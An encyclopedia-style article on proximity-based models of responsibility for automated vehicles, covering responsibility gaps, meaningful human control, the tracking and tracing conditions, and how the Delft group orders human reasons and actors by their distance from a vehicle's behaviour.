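# Proximity-based models of responsibility for automated vehicles

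## Background: automated driving, responsibility gaps and meaningful human control

Proximity-based models of responsibility are proposals about who should answer for harm caused by an automated vehicle, in which software does some or all of the driving. Many people influence what such a vehicle does, including legislators, regulators, the engineers who design it, the person inside it and a cyclist who swerves in front of it. The models rank these people's reasons, from those that bear directly on the vehicle's next movement to those that bear on it only indirectly, and use the ranking to work out who has control. A group of philosophers and engineers, most of them at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, has developed the models since 2019.

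One crash illustrates the problem well. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was walking across a street outside the crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the vehicle was a Volvo SUV fitted with driving software that Uber was still developing. The software was active at the time, and an operator who had been out with the vehicle for about 19 minutes sat in the driver's seat. The road was dry, and the NTSB notes that there was street lighting.

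Several parties might be responsible for the death. Fortune (2019) reported that the operator was watching a video on a mobile device and did not see Herzberg in time. Prosecutors charged the operator in 2020. But Uber had cut back to one safety driver per test vehicle less than five months before the crash, while its competitor Cruise used two. The Uber unit that ran the tests also had neither a standalone safety division nor a formal safety plan. Uber's engineers had written the software, and the company later told investigators that a newer version would have recognised Herzberg and triggered braking more than four seconds before the impact. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) also include the Arizona authorities, who had allowed such tests in order to attract technology companies.

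Which of these people are responsible for Herzberg's death, and on what grounds? The operator was nearest to the event and could have braked. Uber's managers and Arizona's officials were nowhere near it, but without their decisions the operator would not have been alone in the car on that street.

### Who has to watch the road

What the person in the driver's seat must do depends on the level of automation. Levels are usually rated from 0 to 5 on the J3016 scale, published by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) summarises the human's role at these levels. At level 2, the software handles both steering and speed, but the human still counts as the driver and must supervise constantly and intervene when necessary. At level 3, the software drives and the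 human may stop watching the road, but must take over when the vehicle requests it. At level 4, nobody inside has to watch or stand ready, because the software also handles its own failures. Systems at levels 3 and 4 work only within an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds and weather conditions for which their makers designed them.

The Delft group has written mostly about dual-mode vehicles, which either a person or the software can drive, with the person expected to take over from the software. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) gives Tesla's Autopilot as its example. The expectation to take over can be hard to meet. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) cites research in which drivers took between two and 26 seconds to resume control. At 100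 kilometres an hour, a vehicle covers about 55 metres in two seconds and more than 700 metres in 26.

Courts sometimes look beyond the driver's formal duty when assigning responsibility. In Florida in 2019, George McGee bent down to pick up his phone while Autopilot was on, and his Tesla ran a stop sign at about 100 kilometres an hour, hit a parked vehicle and killed a 22-year-old woman, Naibel Benavides Leon. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 33 per cent of the responsibility to Tesla and awarded about 243 million dollars against it, mostly in punitive damages, as the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, 2026) reported. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked an appeals court to throw out or reduce the award. Dividing legal liability by percentage is one way to answer who is responsible, but it leaves the moral basis for the division unexplained.

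### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap arises when a system causes harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that responsibility requires control: a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the particular facts, can freely form a decision and has suitable alternatives to choose from. The operating manual of an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, so an operator who uses the machine as the manual describes takes on responsibility for the result. If the machine does something the manual does not cover, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle in normal use is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

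The rule fails for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because its behaviour no longer follows from anything the manufacturer specified or the operator read. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's owner could have predicted or prevented this. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

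He concedes in a footnote, however, that the manufacturer may still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers. This matters for vehicles because a company can often predict that its vehicles will sometimes swerve, even if it cannot predict a particular swerve, and it can be held responsible for deciding to sell them.

Machine learning is only one source of the responsibility gap. Large organisations cause harm for which no single member is clearly at fault, whether or not they use intelligent machines, and political theorists have long called this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore treat the responsibility gap as four connected problems, each a gap in a different kind of responsibility.

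The culpability gap concerns blame for wrongdoing. In one example, a driver uses a vehicle from one manufacturer, with digital systems from a second company, machine learning from a third and data from many other drivers. One agency regulates the roads, and another issued the driver's licence. A crash happens that was avoidable in principle, but none of these parties could individually have predicted or prevented it, so each has a legitimate excuse.

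A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain to one another what they did and why. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate it with a doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a computer-aided diagnosis. A similar case in automated driving would be a vehicle owner who cannot tell an injured cyclist why the vehicle braked so late, because neither the owner nor the engineers can reconstruct the reason.

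Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain themselves to a public forum, such as a parliament or a court. It fails if, for example, a road authority allows an automated vehicle on public roads but cannot explain that decision after a crash because a private supplier holds the relevant knowledge and will not disclose it.

The active responsibility gap, unlike the others, concerns what people do before any harm occurs. Some people do not recognise that preventing harm is their job, and others recognise it but lack the skill or motivation to do it. Examples include a manager who sees only the technical benefits of testing on public roads and a driver who knows she must supervise the software but has never been trained to do so. Uber's lack of a safety plan looks like a failure of this sort, though it is little evidence of what any individual manager knew or intended.

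Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it fair, at least at first sight, to attribute some culpability for the Tempe crash to Uber and to Arizona's authorities. They object that the legal process relied on too narrow a notion of control when it focused on the operator. On this reading, such cases risk scapegoating as much as impunity.

Not everyone thinks these gaps are a serious problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society rightly accepts this where builders have made the risk as low as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are tolerable. But they reply that nobody yet knows what reasonable care amounts to for artificial intelligence in the way that engineers and courts know it for bridges, and that a purely technical threshold would leave the experts to judge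 themselves. This seems right, but it implies that the gap would become less serious if the standards matured. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that existing definitions of the concept are defective, and proposes replacing them with two narrower notions, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

### Meaningful human control

The Delft group's remedy, meaningful human control, comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics feared, among other things, that after a war crime involving these weapons, nobody could hold any soldier or commander to account. Campaigners, including the organisation Article 36, responded with the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them.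 The principle attracted wide support, but it remained unclear what it required of engineers or legislators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply the missing theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, with weapons as the main case and vehicles as the first extension.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew their account of meaningful human control from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that people are responsible for what they do when they have "guidance control" over it, which requires that the mechanism behind the decision respond to reasons and be the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees someone outside in need of help, but cannot bring himself to leave the house, fails the first requirement because he is not responsive enough to a reason he fully accepts. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons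 but fails the second because the mechanism is not her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the decision mechanism beyond the individual mind to include machines, operators and institutions, and turn the two requirements into necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

Under the **tracking** condition, a system's behaviour must vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The term is Robert Nozick's, from his theory of knowledge, and it has a fairly exact sense. Let *p* be a fact such as "a pedestrian is in the road". A system tracks *p* when two conditional statements hold:

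- if *p* were the case, the system would register *p*;
- if *p* were not the case, the system would not register *p*.

The conditionals cover situations that have not occurred, so a good record is not enough to satisfy them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Meaningful human control requires a system to respond robustly both to the facts and to people's moral reasons, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons had been different. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this with the mercury in a thermometer, which moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. No real system is perfectly reliable, so in practice someone has to decide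 how much responsiveness is enough for a given purpose.

The **tracing** condition requires that at least one person involved in the design or use of the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also appreciate that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. The condition extends a familiar way of thinking about drunk drivers. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but her responsibility traces back to her earlier choice to drink. With an automated vehicle, responsibility may trace back to someone other than the driver, such as a designer.

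The same person or group must have both kinds of understanding. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe how they are divided between manufacturer and driver in dual-mode vehicles. The manufacturer knows the limits of the software, and perhaps also of human attention, but passes responsibility to the driver through terms and conditions. The driver knows that she is responsible, but badly overestimates the vehicle or her own ability to retake control. Tracing therefore fails, even though the driver has agreed to the terms. For this reason, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count training and licensing among the things to design, along with the vehicle and the road.

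Neither condition requires a person to steer the vehicle. A person can sit at the controls and lack meaningful control, for instance if her whole task is to press a button when a light goes on. People far from the vehicle can have meaningful control if it reliably does what their reasons require and they understand their part in this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an automated vehicle that cannot safely interact with pedestrians and cyclists. It may remain under meaningful human control if planners give it a separate lane, where it never encounters them. The planners do not operate the vehicle and its software is no more capable than before, but the arrangement as a whole now responds to the reason not to injure people.

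### Whose reasons?

Meaningful human control does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, and gets the attack she wanted, satisfies both conditions for control and is plainly culpable. How a controlled system behaves therefore depends on which reasons count as relevant, which the 2018 theory deliberately leaves open. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons belong to human beings, such as designers, users or legislators, and hold that the choice among them must be made case by case. For vehicles, they suggest that the system should always comply with the traffic rules and sometimes with the unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not with an individual driver's idiosyncratic reading of them.

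In the Tempe crash, the vehicle failed to respond to the undisputed reason not to hit a pedestrian, but it responded quite well to Uber's wish to test unfinished software in real traffic. Whether it tracked "the relevant reasons of the relevant people" depends on whose reasons those are, which the phrase leaves open. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warned that if designers have to choose reasons without a clear account of relevance, their choices may be arbitrary and morally problematic. They wanted a way to identify different people's reasons and a common framework that shows how those reasons relate to one another and to the system's behaviour.

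Mecacci and Santoni de Sio introduced the proximity scale in their paper on dual-mode vehicles, published online in November 2019 and in print in 2020. The scale orders reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. The work was part of a project on automated driving that ran at Delft from 2017 to 2021. Simeon Calvert, a traffic engineer on the project, developed the scale further with Mecacci in 2020 and built it into a model of how automated vehicles are controlled in traffic.

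## What proximity means: ordering human reasons by their distance from the vehicle's behaviour

On the proximity scale, a driver's intention to brake immediately is close to the vehicle's behaviour, her plan to get home safely is further away, and traffic law is further still. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio built the scale from earlier work by traffic psychologists, who had already divided driving into levels, and philosophers of action, who had studied how people's reasons explain what they do.

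### Michon's three driving tasks

In 1985 the Dutch psychologist John Michon divided driving into three tasks. Strategic planning is the choice of destination and route. Tactical manoeuvring deals with the traffic at hand, such as turning at a junction or accepting a gap. Operational control is the almost automatic actions that make up a manoeuvre, such as turning the wheel or changing gear. The tasks form layers, and the higher ones coordinate and constrain the lower ones. For example, choosing the coast road rules out most of the turns a driver could otherwise take.

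Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use this division to define an agent's control over a system as the extent to which the system's behaviour responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations. This definition suits partial automation well because it allows the software to take over the operational and tactical tasks while the driver keeps the strategic one.

They nevertheless judge operational control "lowly demanding", for two reasons. First, someone who enters a destination and falls asleep still counts as being in control, because the vehicle carries out her plan, even though she neither understands nor influences how it does so. Designers who accepted this as control could overlook cases in which the vehicle's actions diverge from what she wants. Second, the notion applies to software as readily as to people, since a driving program has operational control as long as its operations correspond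 to the car's movements. Only people can be responsible for a crash, so an account that does not separate human from artificial controllers leaves room for responsibility gaps.

Michon's three layers also describe only the driver's tasks, so they leave out the reasons of designers, officials and other road users, who may be involved in meaningful human control.

### What the philosophy of action adds

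Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished three kinds of intention in 1957. A person may open a door intentionally, so that the intention coincides with the action. She may enter a flat with the intention of stealing, so that the intention accompanies the action but concerns a further goal. Or she may intend to see a film tonight but not yet have done anything about it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio take from this the idea that intentions can lie at different distances from action.

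Anscombe connected the three kinds through the question "Why?". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells her best-known example, in which a man moves his arms up and down. If we ask why, the answer is that he is operating a pump. If we keep asking, the answers are that he is pumping water, that he is doing so to poison the people in the house, and that he wants to kill them to bring about world peace. Each answer describes the same movement more broadly. An answer counts only if the man recognises it as something he is doing; if he did not know that he was pumping water, he was not pumping it intentionally. The proximity scale has much the same structure, with a vehicle's movement in place of the man's.

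In the 1980s, Michael Bratman focused mainly on intentions for the future. He argued that they usually belong to larger plans, which settle questions and coordinate a person's later actions with each other and with other people's. A driver who has decided to be home by seven can stop wondering whether to go to the gym first, and her partner can start cooking. The plan works only if she doesn't reconsider it too readily. In 1992 Alfred Mele named intentions for the present "proximal" and intentions for the non-immediate future "distal", and the proximity scale uses his terms.

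Plans still belong to particular people. To cover more public reasons, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio turn to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued in 1975 that rules and norms are reasons for action too. Like plans, they coordinate and structure more immediate intentions, so the scale can extend beyond the driver to governments and society as a whole. But the scale does not capture one part of Raz's theory, because it shows only how far a reason lies from the behaviour. He held that a binding rule also gives people a reason to disregard some of the considerations against obeying it. On this view, a driver should not weigh a red light against being late for work, because the rule excludes lateness from consideration.

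The last idea Mecacci and Santoni de Sio borrow is the "accordion effect", which they credit to Donald Davidson. They use the term for the fact that one action has many valid explanations, depending on how broad a set of reasons the explanation includes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the name comes from Joel Feinberg (1965) and refers to something slightly different. In Davidson's example, someone flips a switch, turns on the light and unintentionally alerts a burglar, and these are three descriptions of one action. In this sense, the accordion effect includes an action's consequences, intended or not, while Anscombe's series contains only what the person understands herself to be doing. The proximity scale is closer to Anscombe's series because it orders reasons, not consequences.

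Davidson also raised a difficulty that applies to vehicles. Suppose Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and could get both at the barber's, but goes there for the haircut. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but only his desire for a haircut explains it. Davidson concluded that the real reason must also be the cause. Similarly, an automated vehicle might stop in front of a police officer who has raised her hand, but only because of a sensor fault. The vehicle's behaviour fits her reason without responding to it. The conditional statements in the tracking condition can be used to detect this, since the vehicle would also have stopped if she had waved it on. Placing her reason on the scale is therefore no evidence that the vehicle responds to it.

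### How the scale works

Philosophers of action wanted to explain how a person's reasons relate to her own actions. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the same structure to the relation between many people's reasons and the behaviour of a system that includes people, vehicles and roads.

The order of reasons is relative. The intention to steer is closer than the plan to go home, but how much closer does not matter. The scale is continuous, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio divide it into classes mainly to make it easier to connect types of reasons with types of people. They allow for more or fewer classes in different contexts, and see Michon's three tasks and Bratman's two kinds of intention as different divisions of the same scale. Later work from Delft generally uses four levels, adding a normative level for laws and values above Michon's three.

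A reason's proximity to the vehicle's behaviour depends on time and complexity. Proximal reasons are close in time to the behaviour, explain it in fine detail and typically cannot be broken down into simpler reasons. Distal reasons are usually further away in time and more general, and they consist of simpler reasons. A complex reason influences the behaviour only through these simpler ones. For example, a vehicle can carry out the plan to go home only by making particular turns, lane changes and speed adjustments.

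Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a vehicle that steers right on a motorway. The driver may have all of the following reasons for wanting it to do so:

1. to steer right;
2. to leave the motorway at this exit;
3. to go home;
4. to go to bed early and be well rested tomorrow;
5. to perform well in her profession.

Each reason explains the one before it, and all five explain the same movement. In the other direction, the driver goes home by taking a certain road, and takes that road by braking, steering right at the crossroads and accelerating again.

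People rarely have a reason at every step. A driver who just wants to go home does not usually plan each acceleration, and a train passenger could not influence the acceleration even if she wanted to. If the occupant of an automated vehicle only enters her home address, the vehicle may steer right at an exit without anyone intending it to at that moment. Her distal reason still needs simpler steps to take effect, but the software now supplies them. Software has no reasons in the sense that the theory requires, so the simplest human reasons behind the turn may be those of the engineers who decided in advance how the vehicle should take exits.

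According to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, traffic law is more distal than any of the driver's plans because governments use it to constrain and coordinate what individuals intend. The first five reasons on the list are connected as means and ends, but the law constrains them from outside and can do so at any point. A driver who explains why she wants to perform well in her profession will not mention the speed limit on the exit road, yet that limit may be her direct reason for slowing to 50 kilometres an hour, with no wider plan in between. The law belongs at the far end because it applies to every driver on every trip.

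### A vehicle on Mars

In ordinary driving, a proximal intention comes immediately before the action or coincides with it. Remote control can delay the action. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a vehicle on Mars that responds very well to someone on Earth, but with a delay of around 14 minutes. Her intention to steer away from a crater is still the most proximal reason for the vehicle's turn, because any broader plan she sends from Earth is subject to the same delay.

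A little notation shows why the order survives. Let *t(r)* be the time between a reason *r* and the behaviour, and let *c(r)* be the complexity of the reason. Reason *a* is clearly more proximal than reason *b* when

- *t(a)* ≤ *t(b)* and *c(a)* ≤ *c(b)*, and at least one of the two is strictly smaller.

A transmission delay increases both *t(a)* and *t(b)* by the same amount, *d*, so the comparison between them does not change. The delay does not affect complexity either.

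The argument assumes that the delay is the same for every reason. That holds for instructions from Earth, which take 14 minutes to arrive, but not for routines that engineers stored in the vehicle before launch. For example, a routine that stops the wheels when the vehicle tilts too far works at once.

The example also shows that proximity does not measure how good someone's control is. A 14-minute delay may be acceptable on an empty plain, but a one-second delay in a remote command to brake could be fatal on a city street, even though it would not change the order of reasons.

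### When time and simplicity come apart

The definition gives a clear answer when the simpler reason is also the closer one in time, but a simple intention can concern a later action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) mentions a plan to blink tomorrow at 3 pm. A vehicle owner has an intention of this kind when she tells her car in the evening to back out of the garage at seven the next morning. A more complex intention can also take effect immediately. An occupant who learns that her father is in hospital may tell the vehicle to go there instead of to her office. This replaces the plan for the whole trip and affects the next turn.

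Neither condition in the definition then settles which reason is closer. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio at one point accurately describe the scale as a "two-dimensional space", but points in such a space have no order until someone decides how to combine the two dimensions. One could take a weighted sum of time and complexity, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose neither weights nor a unit of complexity.

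"Time" is also ambiguous. It can mean the interval between a person forming a reason and the vehicle acting, or the period the reason concerns, which is an instant for "brake now" and perhaps an hour for "go home". *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) extends the scale from vehicles to AI agents that carry out tasks such as managing correspondence. It restates proximity as "temporal and semantic distance" and distinguishes reasons by the scope and timeframe of the action they concern, which is closer to the second meaning.

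The second meaning also applies to more kinds of reasons. Some reasons are motives, which a person forms at a particular time. Others are considerations that count for or against an action whether or not they move anyone, such as the fact that a cyclist could get hurt. Baum and colleagues hold that both types can be proximal or distal. But nobody forms a consideration at a particular time, so the time since its formation is undefined.

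Simplicity raises its own difficulty, because the same reason can appear at several levels. Saving time may be a reason to choose a certain route, to overtake, or not to hesitate at a junction. In *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, Calvert and Mecacci (2020) model a vehicle that overtakes a cyclist and classify the intention not to cause an accident as tactical. Yet they describe it as a general moral intention, and that content would place it near the distal end. They seem to have classified it by the manoeuvre it applies to rather than by how general it is.

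### Distance in space and in society

Calvert and Mecacci also define proximity differently, as how closely "in time and space" people's reasons influence the system's behaviour. They refer to the earlier paper for details, but the two factors in that paper are time and complexity. Physical distance is not a factor, and the Mars example shows why it should not be. A radio signal travels about 250 million kilometres in 14 minutes, yet the intention of the person at the other end is still the most proximal reason.

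The phrase can be read more charitably, since physical distance in traffic is often a good guide to closeness in time. A pedestrian 14 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour is one second away, and her next step matters more to the vehicle's behaviour than that of someone three streets away. Distance stops being a guide to time when a person acts over a radio link or through stored code. Elsewhere in the same paper, Calvert and Mecacci speak of how "closely and directly" people's intentions influence the vehicle, a description that does not depend on location.

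*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), an interview study with 18 experts on automated vehicles, gives proximity further meanings. It sorts the experts' reasons by abstraction, timing, complexity and the role of the decision-maker. Its discussion describes policymakers, the general public and local communities as "socially and institutionally distant", and occupants and other road users as "physically or functionally proximate". Here the distance is between people and the vehicle, whereas the original scale measured the distance of reasons from the vehicle's behaviour. The two distances can differ, since members of the general public are also drivers, passengers and cyclists.

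Suryana and colleagues do not define functional proximity. A natural interpretation is that a person is functionally close if few steps separate her decision from the vehicle's steering and brakes. Social and institutional distance might be the distance between the people involved in a particular traffic situation and the bodies that set standards for everyone.

### Four test cases

Four people's reasons could each make the same automated vehicle slow down or stop. A remote operator sees an obstacle on her screen and sends a command to brake. A police officer at a junction raises her hand. Years ago, a programmer wrote the code that makes the vehicle brake when something blocks its path. A cyclist riding beside the vehicle moves left to avoid a pothole. The table compares the four according to the meanings above, with time measured from when the person formed the reason.

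| Person and reason | Time | Simplicity | Physical distance | Functional distance | Social and institutional distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator: "brake now" | Seconds | Simple | Many kilometres | Short: the command goes to the brakes | Fairly short: she is handling this trip |
| Police officer: "stop here" | Seconds | Simple | A few metres | Longer: the vehicle must recognise the signal | Mixed: she is at the scene but acts for the state |
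| Programmer: "brake if something is in the way" | Years | Simple action, very wide scope | Unrelated to the vehicle's position | Short: the code operates the brakes | Fairly long: she works for the manufacturer |
| Cyclist: "move left here" | Seconds or less | Simple | About a metre | Longer: the vehicle must see and predict her | Short: she is a fellow road user |

As in the Mars case, a remote operator is far from the vehicle in space but close to it by the other measures. If she only approves a detour and leaves the driving to the software, her reason becomes tactical, although she has not moved.

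The police officer is hard to place because two reasons are involved. Her instruction to stop is simple and immediate, but its authority comes from traffic law, which in most countries gives an officer's signal priority over the traffic lights. The original scale can treat the instruction as proximal and the law behind it as distal. She is harder to place in an ordering of people, because she is at the junction but represents a distant institution.

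The measures disagree most about the programmer. She is the furthest from the vehicle's behaviour in time, because she formed her reason years ago and may have left the company since. Functionally, she and the remote operator are the closest, because her code applies the brakes without any further human decision. Simplicity gives no clear result. "Brake" is as simple as an instruction can be, but the condition attached to it covers every vehicle that runs the code and every obstacle it meets, much as a law covers every driver. Suryana and colleagues found designers at all four levels, as one would expect if a single line of code can specify one action and still apply so widely.

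The cyclist comes first by physical distance, but the Tempe crash showed that being close does not ensure that the vehicle responds to her. A cyclist's reasons influence an automated vehicle only if its sensors detect her and its software predicts what she will do. She also does not want to be hit, a reason that is easy to miss if one looks only at her movements. This reason is as immediate as her wish to avoid the pothole, and more general.

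### Does the model need a single ordering?

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that proximity is mainly meant to give an idea of how reasons relate to each other and to the vehicle's behaviour. Some purposes don't require choosing between the table's five columns. For example, an engineer who wants to know whose reasons she has forgotten can use all five, and will probably find more people that way than with any one column.

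Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also sketch a rule by which a vehicle would settle conflicts between reasons according to their proximity. Such a rule needs a single ordering that covers every pair of reasons that can conflict. Suppose the cyclist moves left while the programmer's code keeps the vehicle in the middle of the lane. The cyclist's reason is more proximal in time, but the programmer's is more proximal in functional distance. A vehicle that favours the more distal reason would therefore follow the code if proximity is measured by time, and make room for the cyclist if it is measured by functional distance.

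Simplicity is the best candidate for the primary measure of proximity, provided that it means how complex reasons contain simpler ones and take effect through them. This relation explains why the driver's plan to go home matters to a turn of the wheel, and it does not depend on transmission delays or where anyone is sitting. It also puts the four instructions in the table at about the same level, which seems right because each concerns a single movement. Time and physical distance would then be useful signs of proximity without defining it.

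Containment gives an incomplete ordering of reasons. It can rank "steer right" below "go home", but it can't rank the driver's career plans against the speed limit, because neither contains the other. Comparing them requires another criterion, such as how many people the reason applies to or who has the authority to impose it. Containment also ranks reasons, not the people who have them, so the same person can have reasons at different distances. An officer's instruction to stop is proximal, while her aim of keeping the junction clear for an ambulance is more distal.

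## Who stands where: distant normative actors and proximate operational actors

Proximity is a property of reasons, but the Delft group also uses it to sort people. This works because most kinds of reasons have typical holders. The intention to brake usually belongs to whoever is driving, the plan for the trip to a driver or passenger, and the norms of traffic to governments and society. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's ordering of reasons therefore also orders people, from the driver at the near end to society as a whole at the far end. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2021) describe the people on this scale as "typical endorsers of certain kinds of reasons" in *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons*.

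Engineers and investigators can use this step to find people they might otherwise overlook. If they notice that a truck responds to a delivery schedule, for example, they can ask who drew it up, which may be an individual, a company or a state. Finding the holder of a reason is not enough, because tracing also requires somebody who understands the vehicle and their own responsibility for it.

The word "typical" matters because one person can have reasons at several distances. "Distant normative actor" and "proximate operational actor" are therefore roles, and a minister who sets a speed limit and then drives home has both.

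Calvert and Mecacci also divide actors into those internal and those external to the system, with the driver at one extreme and society at the other. The boundary depends on what counts as the system, and unless it is stated, "internal" and "external" mean little more than "near" and "far". They consider both the individual vehicle and the whole traffic system, which includes traffic law, driver training and trip planning. A legislator is external to the vehicle but internal to the traffic system.

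### How each actor's reasons reach the vehicle

Legislators and regulators want safe, orderly traffic and can enforce it. They approve vehicles, license drivers and decide which roads automated vehicles may use, mostly before any trip begins. *Automated Vehicles*, a short guide for policymakers and manufacturers by Calvert, Johnsen and George, gives the example of a vehicle model whose sensors work badly in low light. The manufacturer can limit the vehicle's operational design domain to good daylight, and the legislature can ban its use outside that domain. This turns the general reason not to harm people into a condition that someone can check before setting off.

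The public holds the values behind these laws but has no direct way to influence a particular vehicle. It applies pressure through elections, protest and the press, often only after a trigger such as a crash. Some of its norms never become law. For instance, Calvert and Mecacci point out that societies may differ in how much freedom they would give a driver rushing to the emergency room, compared with one who is late for work.

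Manufacturers and designers have to satisfy the law, and they also want a comfortable vehicle that sells. Their reasons reach it through its sensors, code and controls, years before a trip and again with every software update. Calvert and colleagues summarise what designers should aim for in a formula:

*Reasons*(software) → *Reasons*(human) + *b*

The software's built-in reasons should approximate human reasons, with a safety buffer *b* to cover any mismatch. The buffer might be extra time for a driver to take over, or a request for confirmation before a manoeuvre. Adding *b* is not ordinary addition, since reasons and seconds have no common unit.

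A company that runs a fleet decides where its vehicles go and when they should arrive. Its planners usually act before the trip, whereas a remote operator can step in during it. *Automated Vehicles* gives the example of a vehicle that will not cross a solid centre line to get past double-parked cars blocking the street. Staff at a traffic management centre can permit it to cross. Their reason concerns a single manoeuvre, but they also need the authority to set aside a rule.

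A driver can influence the vehicle at any moment through the wheel and pedals, while an occupant of a more automated vehicle may only be able to enter a destination and perhaps choose a driving style. Although the person in the front seat sits in the same place, more automation therefore makes her a less proximate actor.

Pedestrians and cyclists want to cross or get past safely, but they depend on the vehicle to interpret their movements. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, add that pedestrians also have to judge from the vehicle's behaviour whether it will stop. Some may learn that automated vehicles brake very reliably, and then step out in front of them on purpose. Unlike the vehicle's users, pedestrians never chose to have automated vehicles on their streets.

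### Later versions of the ordering

Mecacci and colleagues sort the people involved at a zebra crossing into four levels: pedestrians and other vulnerable road users (level 1), drivers and occupants (level 2), the manufacturer's designers (level 3) and the road authority (level 4). They regard the first two levels as about equally proximal, but put pedestrians first on moral grounds, because pedestrians are more vulnerable and suffer more from any lack of control. A person's level therefore does not depend on proximity alone.

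Calvert, Johnsen and George's system proximity framework keeps the original ordering of people and adds designers and policymakers to it by name. It also adds a row for vehicles and one for infrastructure. The vehicle row runs from the operational design domain at the far end to the software's moment-to-moment calculations at the near end. The infrastructure row runs from road design to traffic lights and lane markings. In this framework, people build their reasons into vehicles and roads, which have none of their own. A traffic light, for example, carries out a road authority's intentions when no officials are present.

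Calvert and colleagues concede that the position of some components is debatable, and they do not think the exact position matters. That is reasonable for a checklist of things to design, but it would be less reasonable if someone used the positions to compare how much control different people have.

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) extends the approach to any autonomous system. Calvert reviewed work on weapons, driving and healthcare, consulted six experts on related concepts, and arranged the actors in three layers. The core contains the technology, its user and any remote supervisor. The middle layer contains designers, the people who train users, and the technology's surroundings, including other people. The outer layer contains government, regulators and society. The framework is a general template, and Calvert leaves the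 details to specialists in each field.

| Actor | Zebra-crossing hierarchy | System proximity framework | General framework of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Level 4, through the values behind the law | Far end | Outer layer |
| Government and regulators | Level 4 | Far end | Outer layer |
| Designers and manufacturers | Level 3 | Far end | Middle layer |
| Remote operator | No level of her own | External control agent | Core, at its edge |
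| Driver or occupant | Level 2 | Near end | Core |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | Level 1 | Part of the traffic environment | Middle layer |

Pedestrians and cyclists change position the most between the two arrangements. They come before everyone else in the zebra-crossing hierarchy but share a layer with the designers in the 2025 framework. This is because Mecacci and colleagues ask whose reasons the traffic system should respond to, and pedestrians have a strong claim there. Calvert asks mainly who can control the technology, which pedestrians have little ability to do. Anyone ordering people in this way needs to specify which of these the order measures.

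### Updating: influence after the vehicle is on the road

An ordering of actors does not capture how vehicles and drivers change, so Calvert, Johnsen and George describe two main ways meaningful human control can improve over time.

- **Implicit proximal updating** is learning from experience by the driver or the software. After a near-collision with a vehicle that brakes suddenly, for instance, either may learn to keep a larger distance.
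- **Explicit distal updating** is a deliberate change by someone further away, such as a software update from the manufacturer or a training course that a regulator requires.

The other two combinations are explicit proximal changes, such as a driver switching on a speed limiter, and implicit distal changes, such as a road improvement that happens to help automated vehicles. Calvert and colleagues set both aside because designers cannot rely on them.

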